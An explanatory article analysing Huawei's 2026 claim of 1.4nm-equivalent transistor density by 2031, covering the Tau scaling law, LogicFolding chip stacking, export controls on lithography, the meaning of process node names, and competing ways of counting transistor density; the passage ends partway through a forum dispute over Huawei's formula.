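# What Huawei's target of 1.4nm-equivalent transistor density by 2031 means

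## What Huawei announced in May 2026

On 25 May 2026 the Chinese technology company Huawei announced that by 2031 it expects its high-end chips to have "a transistor density that is equivalent to 14 Å (1.4 nm)" manufacturing processes (Huawei, 2026). A nanometre (nm) is a millionth of a millimetre, and an ångström (Å) is a tenth of a nanometre. He Tingbo, president of Huawei's semiconductor business, gave a keynote speech the same day at a symposium on circuits and systems in Shanghai held by the engineering society IEEE.

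The target stood out because US export controls keep Huawei from using the world's leading chip manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, and keep Chinese manufacturers from buying the most advanced production machines. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC were about five years behind TSMC at the time of the announcement. SMIC's shares rose more than 18% on the news.

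### Chips and transistor density

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip is a piece of silicon that can hold many billions of them, wired into circuits that do calculations and store data. Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of area, usually given in millions per square millimetre (MTr/mm²).

Higher density means more transistors in the same area, so a designer can add processor cores or memory without making the chip larger. It also shortens the wires between circuits, so signals take less time and energy to travel. For decades manufacturers raised density by making transistors smaller, and they labelled each new manufacturing generation, or process node, with a smaller number of nanometres, although those numbers no longer measure any part of the chip.

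Huawei designs chips and relies on other companies, called foundries, to manufacture them. TSMC is the largest foundry, and SMIC is the leading one in China. Intel, an American company, both designs chips and runs its own factories.

### What the 2031 target covers

Huawei's statement about 2031 concerns only the transistor density of the high-end chips it designs. The company did not announce a 1.4nm manufacturing process, either its own or a partner's. The word "equivalent" allows for other ways to reach that density, and Huawei wants to stack two or more layers of transistors and count all of them over the same area. In principle, this could greatly increase density without making any transistor smaller than today's.

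The press release contains no density figure. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026), posted the same day on the Chinese preprint server ChinaXiv, puts Huawei's density at 155 MTr/mm² before stacking and 238 with the first stacked chip. It projects more than 400 by 2031 (in another passage, "toward 400" and beyond between 2026 and 2035). The paper does not mention 1.4nm, so anyone checking the target has to combine a node name from the press release with a number from the paper.

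Huawei did publish projections for speed. In the paper, He expected the fastest processor cores in Huawei's phone chips to go from 3.1 gigahertz in 2026 to 4 gigahertz in 2029. The trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor's account of the keynote, *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026), also listed a projection of more than 5 gigahertz by 2031. Both forecasts are for Huawei's own processors, and neither is a promise that the chips of 2031 will run as fast, or use as little power, as chips from a 1.4nm process.

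On price and volume Huawei gave nothing that an outsider could test later. He called the plan "economically viable" in her paper but attached no costs to it, and the press release has no production numbers. Nor did Huawei name a foundry for the chips of 2031. In her acknowledgments He thanked "foundry, equipment, EDA, and system partners" without saying who they are. (EDA, electronic design automation, is the software with which engineers lay out chips.)

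Several news reports overstated what Huawei had promised. Bloomberg wrote that Huawei "will start making 1.4-nanometer chips by 2031" and that TSMC would mass-produce "the same product" in 2028. A stacked chip made with an older process and a chip made with TSMC's new process are different products, even if they have the same number of transistors per square millimetre. Bloomberg also said that the nanometre figure indicates transistor size, which is no longer true. Tom's Hardware, in *Huawei claims sanctions-busting breakthrough with 1.4nm-class chips by 2031* (2026), wrote of "1.4nm-class" transistors but stated the density claim correctly later in the article.

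Other outlets reported the density target as a performance target. The Chinese business magazine Caixin reported, in *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026), that Huawei expected to match the performance of the industry's leading 1.4nm chips. IntelliNews' *Tau Scaling Law* describes the chips as running "as fast as if they had been shrunk to a mere 1.4nm". Density alone cannot support either claim, because a chip's speed also depends on transistor switching speed, supply voltage and how much heat the device can shed. An older process is usually at a disadvantage in switching speed and supply voltage.

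Che, Baptista and Hall (2026) correctly reported for Reuters on the day of the announcement that Huawei expected to design chips with a density equivalent to 1.4nm processes. Caixin also reported the claim correctly a week later, in *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026).

### The Tau scaling law

Huawei presented the density target as one result of the Tau scaling law, a broader idea that engineers should judge progress by how much they shorten signal and processing times rather than by how small they make transistors. In circuit theory, τ (tau) is a time constant, roughly the time a signal needs to switch from one state to the other. It equals the resistance of the signal's path times its capacitance (τ = R × C). According to He, the idea applies at four levels: the switching of a transistor, the passage of a signal through a circuit, computing and memory access on a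 chip, and the exchange of data between chips in a large system. Her rule is that each generation divides τ by an improvement factor α (τₙ₊₁ = τₙ / α). Based on Huawei's production experience, she puts α at about 1.3 a year for phones, 1.5 for self-driving vehicles and up to 10 for AI workloads. At 1.3 a year, delays would fall to about a quarter of their starting length in five years.

He's argument for the change starts from the slowdown of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Until about 2005, she writes, engineers could lower the voltage as transistors shrank, so each generation was also faster and more efficient. That stopped, and the gains from shrinking have also flattened since the 7nm generation. The resistance and capacitance of the short wires between neighbouring transistors now account for much of the delay, so making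 transistors smaller helps less than it used to. Designing a chip for a 2nm process costs more than a billion dollars, and the cost per transistor has begun to rise on the most advanced processes.

From this He concludes that small transistors benefited users only because they switch faster and signals travel a shorter distance between them. If the real gain is time, shrinking transistors is one of several ways to get it, and a company without access to the newest machines can pursue the others. "Losing geometric scaling does not mean losing time scaling," she said in the keynote, as quoted in KrASIA's *Huawei proposes Tau scaling law to extend chip advances beyond Moore's law*.

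The most important of these other ways is LogicFolding, Huawei's name for splitting a circuit across layers of transistors that it bonds face to face. A wire that used to run sideways across the chip can then take a short vertical path to the other layer. LogicFolding also links the Tau law to the 2031 target. The formula for τ doesn't give a density, and a company could shorten its delays considerably without increasing the number of transistors per square millimetre. LogicFolding raises the density figure because transistors in the second layer are counted over the same area.

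Calling this a law overstates it. The value of α differs between applications, and He derives it from Huawei's own products, so the formula describes a pace that Huawei hopes to keep up. Kitty Fok of the market research firm IDC told Bloomberg that the Tau law summarises trends already under way in the industry, though Huawei appears to be the first company to have worked them into a coherent theory. Huawei says it has designed and mass-produced 381 chips on Tau principles since 2020. But it also says the phone chips of autumn 2026 were the first to use LogicFolding, so the 381 chips are not evidence that stacking works.

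### Lithography and export controls

Chip manufacturers use lithography to print patterns with light. A machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, and the factory repeats the process layer after layer. Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Chip manufacturers began using them in high-volume production in 2019, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel all rely on them now.

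A factory with only DUV machines can make patterns finer than one exposure allows by building each pattern in several steps. This method, called multi-patterning, adds time, cost and chances for error. Bloomberg described an industry consensus that mass production at 5nm and beyond requires EUV, but He Tingbo told reporters after her speech that Huawei could advance significantly without it.

Huawei has had to plan this way because of two sets of restrictions. The first limits the chips it can buy. In 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List of foreign firms that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. In 2020 Washington extended its export controls to any firm that uses American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). An amendment that August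 covered chips from any source with such equipment or software, including TSMC (Congressional Research Service, 2022). TSMC's factories depend on American tools, so Huawei lost its main supplier of advanced chips. "Geometric scaling plateaued for us six years ago," He said in the keynote.

The other set concerns the machines SMIC may buy. In 2019 ASML was waiting for permission to ship an EUV machine worth $150 million to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. After pressure from the White House, the Dutch government decided not to renew the export licence, as Reuters reported in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. In December 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce added SMIC to the Entity List and said it would apply a presumption of denial to licences for anything uniquely required to produce chips at 10nm or below, explicitly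 including EUV technology.

ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China. It repeated this to Reuters in June 2026, after Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary suspected one might have reached the country. US officials have published no evidence for the suspicion. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine, but a prototype is far from a machine that a factory can run day and night.

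For years, ASML legally sold DUV machines to China, including those SMIC uses. The Netherlands tightened its rules for the more advanced models in September 2023, and a few months later ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) confirmed that the Dutch government had partly withdrawn a licence for two of them. A proposed US law, the MATCH Act, would extend the limits to more DUV machines and to support for those already in Chinese factories, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). This would affect Huawei's plan more directly than the EUV ban does, because the plan depends on its manufacturer keeping its DUV machines running. In early December 2026 the act was still a proposal, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise".

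### From announcement to product

In May, every figure for density, speed and efficiency came from Huawei. Che and colleagues pointed out that the company had provided no independent performance data, and nobody outside Huawei and its partners had a chip to examine. The second version of He's paper, which she posted in July, gives more detail on the first stacked chip and on later plans, but it is also Huawei's own account.

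The chip, called Kirin 2026 in He's papers, has since gone on sale as the Kirin 9050 Pro. Huawei launched the first phone with it, the folding Mate XT 2, on 7 September 2026, as reported in China Daily's *Huawei introduces latest tri-fold smartphone featuring new Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). The Mate 90 Pro Max followed on 1 October and another folding phone, the Mate X8, on 24 November. Outside laboratories can now buy the chip, take it apart and compare it with what He presented in Shanghai.

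Huawei has so far kept the stacked chip for its expensive phones. The cheaper Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro use the Kirin 9030 and 9035 instead, according to Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, told reporters before the October launch that advanced manufacturing capacity in China "remains very limited" and that Huawei's AI chips draw on the same capacity. Stacking worsens the shortage because each chip takes more wafers, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). Huawei has not disclosed who manufactures the Kirin 9050 Pro, though industry observers widely believe it is SMIC.

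## What "1.4nm" and "equivalent" mean

Until the mid-1990s, the name of a process node was a real length on the chip. That one number could describe both the gate length and the metal half-pitch because the two were nearly the same for a long time, as the journalist Samuel Moore wrote in *The Node Is Nonsense*. The gate length was the distance between the two ends of a transistor, which sit on either side of the gate that switches the current on and off. The metal half-pitch was half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next.

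Manufacturers usually made these features about 30% smaller each generation. Shrinking a rectangle's sides to 0.7 of their length roughly halves its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many transistors fit in the same space. This is why each node name was roughly 0.7 times the previous one, as in 90, 65, 45 and 32 nm.

The two measurements diverged in the mid-1990s. A shorter gate makes a faster transistor, so engineers shrank gates more quickly than anything else, and the 130nm node had 70 nm gates. The industry website SemiWiki compared gate lengths with node names at Intel and TSMC. It found that the two matched down to 500 nm, and that from there to 32 nm the gates were shorter than the name. Gates became longer than the name when manufacturers adopted FinFETs, transistors in which the current flows through a thin upright fin. Intel's 22nm process of 2011, its first with FinFETs,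 had 26 nm gates, a half-pitch of 40 nm and fins 8 nm wide. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who chaired the industry's technology roadmap, told Moore that by then the node number had "absolutely no meaning".

Node names kept falling anyway. In TelecomTV's *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, Mark Bohr of Intel complained that some companies had moved to the next name with little or no increase in density. He was talking about Intel's competitors, but others shared the complaint. IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), which Gargini led, has a figure titled "Industry unrealistic node nomenclature".

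The number in a process name can also fall when the main dimensions stay the same. TSMC made its N6 process denser than N7 through better cell layouts, without directly shrinking the spacing of gates and wires, according to Ahmad and Wagner (2026) in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis on chips it had taken apart.

### Names and dimensions today

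Intel's most advanced process on the market is 18A, named for 18 Å, or 1.8 nm. In Intel's Panther Lake processors, which use 18A, the finest wires repeat every 36 nm, 20 times the length in the name. Gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next, is larger. Ahmad and Wagner put its practical lower limit at 48 nm, even with EUV.

Laboratories have not gone far below that. *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) includes a paper on experimental stacked transistors with a gate pitch of 42 nm, described in the paper's title as a first demonstration. A line 1.4 nm wide would be about seven silicon atoms across, and no wire, gate or fin on a "1.4nm" chip will be that narrow.

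The gap between node names and physical dimensions will probably widen. In the roadmap of the Belgian research institute imec, node names continue down to 0.3 nm in 2038, but gate pitch stops shrinking in 2030 at the A10 node, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

The number 1.4 is 2 times 0.7, the next step in the old series. Under the old rule, a 1.4nm process would be twice as dense as a 2nm one. TSMC promises in *An Innovation Pioneer* that its A14 process will have "more than 20%" higher logic density than its 2nm process, N2.

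For Huawei, which has been working with a 7nm-class process, the gap between name and density is even larger. If node names were lengths, going from 7 nm to 1.4 nm would make every dimension five times smaller and fit 25 times as many transistors into the same area. Huawei projects an increase from 155 million transistors per mm² to more than 400 million by 2031, a factor of about 2.6. No foundry's 1.4nm process will come close to 25 times the density of a 7nm process either.

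### Two proposals to replace node names

In 2020 Gargini proposed that the industry describe a process with three numbers: the gate pitch (G), the metal pitch (M) and the number of tiers, or layers of transistors (T). The 5nm chips then about to appear would have been G48M36T1. SMIC's N+3 process, which Huawei used for its last planar phone chip, would be G57M32.5T1 by Ahmad and Wagner's measurements. If Huawei bonded two layers of N+3 together, the label would become G57M32.5T2, and readers could tell that the extra density came from stacking.

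H.-S. Philip Wong, a Stanford professor who was also a vice president for research at TSMC, and other academics proposed measuring whole computing systems by three densities per square millimetre: logic transistors, memory cells, and connections between logic and memory. For a chip with several tiers, they counted everything above the same square millimetre. Huawei counts its stacked transistors the same way, so it did not invent the practice to make its own chips look better.

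Neither system has displaced node names. Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, told Moore that even an imperfect agreed measure would be more useful than the existing names, but that no single number could measure how good a process is. Gregg Bartlett of GlobalFoundries, a manufacturer that gave up on 7nm in 2018, doubted that the industry needed a new measure. He argued that only three companies were still competing at the leading edge and that they had a limited number of customers.

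### What to call SMIC's N+3

SMIC's name for its process, N+3, doesn't include a nanometre figure, and outsiders who have assigned one disagree. Ahmad and Wagner call N+3 a third-generation 7nm process comparable to TSMC's N6. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, published by the review site Notebookcheck, places it roughly one step above other foundries' 6nm-class processes. TechInsights, another firm that takes chips apart, described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology" in *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025).

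These labels differ partly because Ahmad and Wagner's is based on dimensions and density, while TechInsights wrote about performance. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 has the same 57 nm gate pitch as N6 and is about 5% denser, which leaves it some way from the 5nm class. They estimate that SMIC's next generation, which they call N+4, could match the density of TSMC's N5 at about 138 MTr/mm², compared with 113 for N+3. The TechInsights article has no measurements to support its comparison.

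Bùi and SemiAnalysis disagree more directly. Bùi puts SMIC's previous process, N+2, about level with TSMC's N6, while SemiAnalysis puts N+3, one generation later, at that level. SemiAnalysis has the better evidence because it cut open N+3 and N6 chips and published the dimensions. Bùi also notes that neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed which processes the new chip uses.

Huawei's own wording is closer to the 7nm label. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) states that shrinking beyond "what the industry calls the 7-nanometer node" requires EUV machines that Huawei cannot get.

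A single dimension can make N+3 look far more advanced than it is. Its finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm on Intel's Panther Lake. But those wires only make connections inside a cell, and overall N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's 18A process, according to SemiAnalysis. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* took the tighter wiring to mean that N+3's transistor density was 10% higher than Panther Lake's, and inferred that SMIC was moving towards 3–5nm technology, but the measurements do not support this.

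### What "equivalent" can mean

People disagree on what to call even a planar process that laboratories have measured, and it is harder still to say what is equivalent to 1.4nm. Huawei's claim could have three meanings, which would place very different demands on its manufacturer.

The most demanding interpretation is that each tier would be as dense as a planar chip from a 1.4nm process. SMIC or another manufacturer would then have to print much finer patterns than it does now. Huawei has not claimed this. In her May paper, He attributes the gains of the first stacked chip to rearranging circuits "at a fixed device node", without a new lithography step. She expects later chips to have three, four or more tiers. Some shrinking could still contribute, and Ahmad and Wagner think the density jump planned for 2031 implies a third tier, some use of EUV or a much denser planar process. Even with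 some shrinking, no single tier would have to match a 1.4nm process.

Equivalence could also mean equal density per footprint, the area a chip covers seen from above, with the transistors on all tiers counted. Huawei's figures work this way, since He describes the footprint of a folded circuit as the "projected area of the two-tier stack". In TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, Dan Hutcheson compares stacking to the move from houses on ever smaller lots to apartment buildings, which fit more homes on an acre even if no home gets smaller. Three tiers at the planar chip's 155 MTr/mm² would add up to 465 if stacking took up no space, which is already more than Huawei projects for 2031. Stacking does take up space, so the first two-tier chip reaches 238, less than double the planar chip's density.

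Finally, equivalent could mean that the chip runs as fast as one from a 1.4nm process and uses as little power. Huawei's statement about 2031 doesn't mention speed or power. When He reports both for the first stacked chip, she compares it with Huawei's previous phone chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro, rather than a chip from a more advanced process. She also points out that the Tau law is about time, not energy, so a stacked chip that ran faster but used more power would still obey it.

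Only density per footprint fits what Huawei has published, and other companies' figures would also rise if counted this way. Ahmad and Wagner applied the method to AMD's MI450X, an AI processor that stacks a chip made on TSMC's N2 on one made on its N3P, and got a theoretical 460 MTr/mm² in 2026. For Huawei they expect 295 in 2031, using a stricter count than the one behind Huawei's figure of more than 400. If 295 counts as 1.4nm-equivalent, AMD's processor is already well past that level. Comparing a stacked Huawei chip with a planar one from TSMC or Intel therefore gives Huawei an advantage that comes from the counting method.

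### The case for and against the label

Huawei can fairly say that it is no looser with names than the foundries. TSMC's 1.4nm isn't a length either, and Huawei at least said that it was comparing transistor density, which a laboratory can check once the chip is on sale.

Another argument is that buyers care about results. If small transistors mattered only for the speed they brought, as He argues, buyers have no reason to mind a factory that reaches the same speed by stacking. Gargini made a similar point about density in 2020, well before Huawei's announcement. Gargini expected lithography to reach its limit around 2029 and said that after that "the way forward is to stack".

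But the argument from results also counts against the label, because buyers care about more than density. A new foundry process normally improves speed and power use as well. TSMC says A14 will be denser than N2 and will also run up to 15% faster at the same power, or use up to 30% less power at the same speed. A customer who hears "1.4nm" will expect all of these improvements. Caixin reported that Zhang Binlei of the consultancy ZICC warned against treating the target as a true 1.4nm node because, in his view, a new architecture can't remove the performance gaps between manufacturing generations.

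A large gain in nominal density can shrink to a small one in a real design and come with a loss of speed. *Breaking the Myth of Four-Tier Stacked Transistors for Logic* (Jin, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Peking University, compared four tiers of transistors with two, using design rules for a future "2A" node (nominally 0.2 nm). Four tiers made each standard cell 40% shorter, but when the researchers laid out a complete small processor core, its area fell by only 12.8% and it ran 10.9% slower at the same power. The extra connections between tiers added resistance and capacitance, which slowed the circuits. These percentages do not carry over to Huawei's chips, because the study stacked transistors within each cell, while Huawei bonds two finished layers together.

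The label also leaves out cost. Hutcheson, who thinks LogicFolding is just a new name for advanced packaging, writes that the idea of stacking logic is five decades old and has seen little adoption because of cost and heat. A stacked chip that matched the density of a 1.4nm process could still be more expensive to make.

The claim is legitimate as a statement about density. But the "1.4nm" label was a poor choice, because it suggests speed and efficiency that Huawei hasn't promised. "More than 400 million transistors per square millimetre, counting all tiers" would have been clearer and easier to check.

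### Which 1.4nm process?

Even as a density claim, the target needs a reference process. TSMC and Intel have announced separate processes named for 14 Å, called A14 and 14A respectively. Huawei named neither and referred to "14 Å (1.4 nm) processes" in the plural, which suggests it meant a general class of technology.

News outlets supplied the missing point of comparison themselves. Quartz (2026) equated Huawei's target with the benchmark that TSMC aims to reach in mass production from 2028. The trade publication All About Industries described it as the level that TSMC and Intel plan to reach in 2028 and 2029. Ahmad and Wagner wrote "14A-equivalent", using Intel's name. TechSoda compared Huawei with "TSMC's 14A", but TSMC has no process by that name.

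Silicon Semiconductor's detailed report on He's keynote includes the projection of more than 400 MTr/mm², but does not connect it to 1.4nm or to any competitor's process. Caixin reports that He announced the 1.4nm target at the conference. She may have linked the two on stage, but neither outlet reports that she did. Although unconfirmed, it is reasonable to assume that 400 MTr/mm² and "1.4nm" describe the same goal, because both refer to the density of Huawei's chips in 2031.

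The choice of process for comparison matters because A14 and 14A may not have the same density. Neither was in production when Huawei made its announcement, and TSMC has described A14's density as a percentage above N2's, not as a number of transistors per mm². Testing the claim means choosing a process, estimating its density and counting transistors the same way on both sides. The counting method alone can change the answer considerably. He gives 155 MTr/mm² for Huawei's last planar phone chip, while Ahmad and Wagner, who took that chip apart, put its process at 113 MTr/mm².

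## How transistor density is counted

Huawei's density figure for SMIC's N+3 process is 155 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), while an outside estimate is 113. Both can be calculated from the same two lengths. The figures differ because Huawei's formula leaves out the gaps between logic gates.

Designers build logic circuits from standard cells, small ready-made blocks placed side by side in rows. The height of a row is called the cell height. Gates cross each row at a regular spacing called the gate pitch. Each gate controls two transistors, one of each complementary type (NMOS and PMOS), so an area one gate pitch wide and one cell height tall holds two transistors.

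### Huawei's formula

In her May paper, He divides those two transistors by the area they occupy:

Density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm in Huawei's last planar phone chip. Their product, 12,996 square nanometres, is the area of two transistors. A square millimetre is a trillion square nanometres, so the density is 153.9 MTr/mm². Huawei's density claims start from 155 MTr/mm², less than 1% above this outside measurement. A cell height 1.6 nm smaller than the measured one would account for the difference.

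Intel was already measuring scaling this way in August 2016, when its Mark Bohr told a developer conference that the company multiplied gate pitch by cell height (James, 2017, *Intel's 10nm Enigma*). Intel used the measure to show how much its logic cells shrank with each generation, on average to about 0.46 of their previous area.

Bohr later called the measure "a step in the right direction" in his editorial on TelecomTV, but objected that it left out some of the finer design rules and the different types of cells in a real design. He added that it only compared a process with its predecessor, while customers needed an absolute number of transistors per square millimetre. Huawei's version gives an absolute number because it has two transistors in the numerator, but Bohr's other objections still apply to it.

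### The Bohr metric

The measure that Bohr recommended instead averages two common cells. One is a two-input NAND gate, a simple logic gate with four transistors. The other is a scan flip-flop, a larger cell that stores one bit and has extra circuitry for testing the chip. New Electronics' *Intel fellow calls for standardised density metric* gives the formula as:

Density = 0.6 × (transistors in the NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the flip-flop ÷ its area)

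The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in typical designs. Bohr said the industry had used the formula before and dropped it several generations earlier, although WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* says its writers had never heard of the formula.

Older measures had stopped working because manufacturers found ways to save space without shrinking the main dimensions. The most popular measure multiplied gate pitch by metal pitch, the spacing of the wires. Foundries then shortened cells at the same metal pitch by running fewer wires through them, and other improvements made cells narrower at the same gate pitch. Neither change affected the older measure. The Bohr metric includes these savings because it uses the area of finished cells.

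WikiChip Fuse calculated the density of Intel's 10nm process, which has a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 272 nm. A NAND gate is three gate pitches wide, so its four transistors occupy 272 × 162 nm, a density of 90.8 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). The flip-flop's density is around 121 MTr/mm². With a 60% weight for the NAND gate and 40% for the flip-flop, the average is about 102.9 MTr/mm², close to the 100.8 that Intel reported.

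### Why the results differ

A NAND cell has two gates side by side, each controlling two transistors. The cell is three gate pitches wide, two for the gates and one for the gap that manufacturers leave between neighbouring cells to isolate them electrically. On N+3, the four transistors therefore occupy 3 × 57 nm by 228 nm, a density of 102.6 MTr/mm², which is exactly two thirds of the result from Huawei's formula.

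A flip-flop also loses space to isolation, but the loss is spread over many more transistors. Ahmad and Wagner's total of 113.4 MTr/mm² for N+3 implies a flip-flop density of about 130 MTr/mm², which is 84% of what Huawei's formula gives. A flip-flop with 32 transistors in 19 gate pitches, for example, would have this density.

Huawei's formula assumes there are no gaps between cells in a row of logic, so its result is an upper limit that no ordinary row reaches. Its result also doesn't change when manufacturers narrow the gaps. They used to leave two gate pitches between cells, while SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6 leave one. With the older, wider gap, a NAND gate on N+3 would be four gate pitches wide and have a density of 77 MTr/mm², but Huawei's formula would still give 154.

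The Bohr figure for N+3 is partly an estimate. Ahmad and Wagner give densities for N+3, N6 and two possible future SMIC processes, and the Bohr figure for all four is 73.7% of what Huawei's formula would give. This constant ratio suggests that they assumed the same cell widths throughout and did not measure a flip-flop in each process. In WikiChip Fuse's calculation, Intel's flip-flop was somewhat more compact relative to the gate pitch. If N+3 had the same proportions, its Bohr density would rise to about 116, so the uncertainty from this source is only a few per cent.

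Errors in the dimensions can have a much larger effect. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* examined why chips such as Huawei's Kirin 9000 and Apple's M1 Max had never reached the 171 MTr/mm² commonly assumed for TSMC's 5nm process, and concluded that the assumed density was wrong. Ahmad and Wagner now put the density of that process at about 138 MTr/mm².

### Converting Huawei's figures

For N+3, the Bohr metric gives 113.4 MTr/mm² and Huawei's formula gives 153.9, a ratio of about 0.737. Multiplying Huawei's other figures by this ratio roughly converts them to the scale most outside analysts use. The first stacked chip's 238 becomes about 175, and the 400 projected for 2031 becomes about 295.

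This matches Ahmad and Wagner's figure for 2031, so they probably converted Huawei's own projection rather than making an independent forecast. TechSoda reported their figure, 295, as Huawei's target density, without mentioning that Huawei's own figure was more than 400.

The conversion assumes that the ratio stays the same until 2031. Intel's 10nm process offers some support for this, since its reported density is also 74% of what Huawei's formula would give. But a more compact flip-flop or a different way of isolating cells would change the ratio, and cells designed for stacking might too. For the stacked chip, the conversion also assumes that Huawei started with the same formula and adjusted for the additional tier. He has not published the steps that lead to 238.

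Huawei also gives two figures for the size of the increase. Going from 155 to 238 is a 53.5% gain, but the abstract of He's paper rounds it up to 55%. Both percentages appear in the July version of the paper, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Huawei used 53.5% when it presented the chip in detail in November, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal ifeng.

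### Utilisation

Both formulas describe an area completely filled with cells, but designers cannot fill a chip that tightly. The wires that connect the cells run in layers above them, and packing the cells too closely leaves too little room for the wires. Ahmad and Wagner write that the transistor layer sets an upper bound on density and the wiring limits how much of it a design can use. Utilisation, the share of a chip's logic area that working cells fill, is 68% for Huawei's phone chips, according to He.

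Huawei's figure of 155 does not include this reduction, since the formula gives 154 for a completely filled area. Multiplying 154 by 0.68 gives 105, which is still too high because it leaves out the isolation between cells. Multiplying the Bohr figure of 113 by 0.68 gives a better estimate of about 77 million logic transistors per square millimetre, half the number Huawei published.

The table applies the same steps to Huawei's later figures. Only the Bohr density in the top row comes from Ahmad and Wagner's examination of a chip. The other values in the last two columns are calculated with a fixed ratio and a fixed utilisation of 68%, and He does not say whether 68% also holds for stacked chips.

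| MTr/mm² of footprint | Huawei's figure | Bohr metric | Bohr metric at 68% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro (planar, 2025) | 155 | 113 | 77 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro (two tiers, 2026) | 238 | about 175 | about 119 |
| Projection for 2031 | more than 400 | more than 295 | more than 200 |

Foundries' figures would fall in the same way. A Bohr density is also calculated for cells packed edge to edge, and no company's logic reaches it across a whole chip. Comparing the last column with a competitor's published density would therefore be unfair.

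### Memory and analogue circuits

Neither formula covers parts of a chip not made of standard cells. The largest of these is usually SRAM, the fast memory that processors use as cache. Manufacturers draw SRAM cells under special rules and optimise them for a single purpose, so transistors can be packed much more closely in SRAM than in logic. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the densest SRAM cell on N+3 measures 0.026 square micrometres. With six transistors per cell, this is about 231 MTr/mm², twice the Bohr density of the same process.

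Complete memory blocks are less dense because they also need circuits to read and write the cells. One cache block that Ahmad and Wagner measured in Huawei's planar chip stores 128 kilobytes in 0.0392 mm². At six transistors per bit, that is 160 MTr/mm² counting only the transistors in the cells, still well above the density of the logic. A chip with a lot of cache can therefore have more transistors per square millimetre than the Bohr metric suggests, as WikiChip Fuse pointed out. To address this, Bohr proposed that manufacturers publish their SRAM cell size alongside the logic density.

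Analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as radio waves and supply voltages, lower a chip's average transistor density because they often need large transistors. They also gain little from a finer process.

Memory matters especially for Huawei's stacked chip. Photographs of the Kirin 9050 Pro show two pieces of silicon of the same size, one for the main computing logic and the other for SRAM and cache, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Downing's Tom's Hardware report, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (2026), also described the lower piece as mostly cache and input/output circuits. If so, a formula based on logic cells poorly describes about half the silicon in the chip.

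A third method divides the total number of transistors on a chip, including those in memory and analogue circuits, by the chip's area. Bohr rejected this as a way to compare processes because the result depends heavily on design choices such as cache size. It also requires a reliable transistor count and area, and companies can be vague about both. In 2026 IBM announced an experimental stacked-transistor process with 100 billion transistors "in the size of a fingernail". IBM said this meant about 150 mm², which gives the 666 MTr/mm² in the headline of More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026). This figure isn't comparable with Huawei's 400 or a foundry's Bohr density because they are calculated differently.

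### Smaller cells or stacking?

Huawei's formula has no term for the number of tiers. This led to a dispute in *The Truth Behind Huawei's 1.4nm LogicFolding Claim*, a thread Nenni opened on SemiWiki's forum, over what the figure of 238 MTr/mm² means.

One participant took the formula literally and noted that 155 MTr/mm² fits a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, the dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner measured. To get 238 MTr/mm² from the same formula, at least one dimension has to shrink. He suggested a gate pitch of 50 nm and a cell height of 168 nm, which would mean a much finer manufacturing process. He also raised the possibility that LogicFolding had shortened the cells by running some of their internal wiring vertically.

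Another participant replied that He's phrase "at a fixed device node" rules out smaller cells, so the whole 1.53-fold gain must come from stacking. The participant also considered the paper's formula incomplete because, he said, it omits a factor that appears on one of Huawei's slides. That factor is for design-technology co-optimisation (DTCO), which means adjusting the process and the cell layouts together to save space.

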